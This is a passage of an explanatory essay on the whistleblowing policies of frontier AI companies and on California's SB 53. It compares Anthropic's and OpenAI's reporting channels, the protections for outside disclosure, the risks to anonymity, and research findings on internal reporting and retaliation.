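The companies filled in the survey themselves, so it shows what they promise rather than how they behave. The Anthropic row describes the company's arrangement as of December 2025, and Anthropic's current safety policy lets staff choose among recipients for their reports. SB 53's monthly updates also apply to covered employees of large developers, regardless of company policy.

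Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that the company told the Future of Life Institute its whistleblowing rules also covered credible safety concerns that might not violate any policy, but that it had not published those rules. A researcher thinking of joining Anthropic therefore could not check whether the rules cover a disagreement over a 5% risk estimate.

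OpenAI has broadened its policy on raising AI safety concerns to include uncertain risks. In the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the AI safety category covered violations of law, regulation or company policy. The January 2026 version covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm. But OpenAI (2026) also tells staff that if a decision was well intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

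The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. In the example, the executives have already seen all the evidence, so the team could quickly conclude that they made a proper business decision and close the case. The team can also send the report to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. That would be more valuable, because people who had not yet made up their minds could compare the reasoning behind the two estimates. The policy does not give the researcher a right to demand this referral or to appeal.

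OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and usually gives an update within 30 days, but for safety concerns it promises only to tell the employee when the review has finished. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. It also noted that the policy did not commit to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

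The content of an anonymous report can help a company identify the sender, even if the hotline stores no data about them. Suppose 40 people have seen the test results, but only three of them argued in meetings that the risk was several times the official figure. A report that makes the same argument would narrow the search to those three. Leaving out the details would protect the researcher better but make the 5% estimate much less convincing. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the sender.

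### Which outsiders count?

In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said its policy broadly protected disclosures to outside parties when internal channels fail. The question gave regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples, but OpenAI specified in a note beside its answer that the policy protected disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws. The 2026 version of the policy adds Congress and refers staff to the California attorney general for potentially catastrophic safety issues. Staff don't have to tell the company first.

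The same policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The researcher could therefore take the 5% and the evidence to the attorney general, who may have no AI specialists, but would risk dismissal for sending the same file to METR, which could evaluate it. AIWI's Third Opinion service partly solves this problem by letting insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The researcher could ask, for instance, how much weight to give a certain kind of test failure, without naming the model or the company.

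A company policy also protects employees less than a legal right does. AIWI warns that standard American employment contracts, which let either side end the job at any time, may let the company override its own policy. It advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, even internally.

### What research on whistleblowers can add

People usually raise concerns within their own organisation first. About three-quarters of those who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had done so, according to the open letter *Call on AI Companies*. AIWI found the same in all six cases it examined of publicly named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies, who raised their concerns internally and then went outside. This pattern partly reflects how AIWI found the cases, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem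 seldom becomes a named whistleblower.

AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the commission has documented involved people who reported internally first. This looks like a strong reason to go straight to a regulator, but most people report internally anyway. If 75% of all whistleblowers started inside and they accounted for 95% of retaliation, their risk would be about six times that of people who started outside:

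(95 / 75) / (5 / 25) ≈ 6.3

The true ratio could be quite different, because the 75% is a share of people who won awards and the 95% is a share of people who suffered retaliation. Some gap is still likely, since a company can't punish a person it doesn't know about. Going to the attorney general first may be safer for the researcher, but it takes away the executives' chance to reconsider before the release.

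*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they did. An AI company should therefore be careful about relying on its staff's answers to "Would you report a serious danger?" The studies were about wrongdoing, and people may behave differently when they simply estimate a risk to be higher than their boss does.

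Many internal reports can be a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied American companies through records from NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's anonymous reporting system. Companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. Perhaps early reports helped managers fix problems, or perhaps well-run companies attract more reports and get into less trouble. Either way, executives can't infer from a fall in reports that their company has become safer.

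The NAVEX records mostly cover ordinary problems such as harassment, theft and accounting. An investigator can often confirm these, but nobody can confirm a 5% chance of catastrophe the same way. For reports like the researcher's, a company could instead publish how many it received, how many reached the board, and how often one delayed a release or led to another test. Anthropic has committed to monitoring how well staff comply with its reporting policy, but when AIWI reviewed the policy, the company had not promised to publish the results. Starting January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized information about the employee reports it has reviewed.
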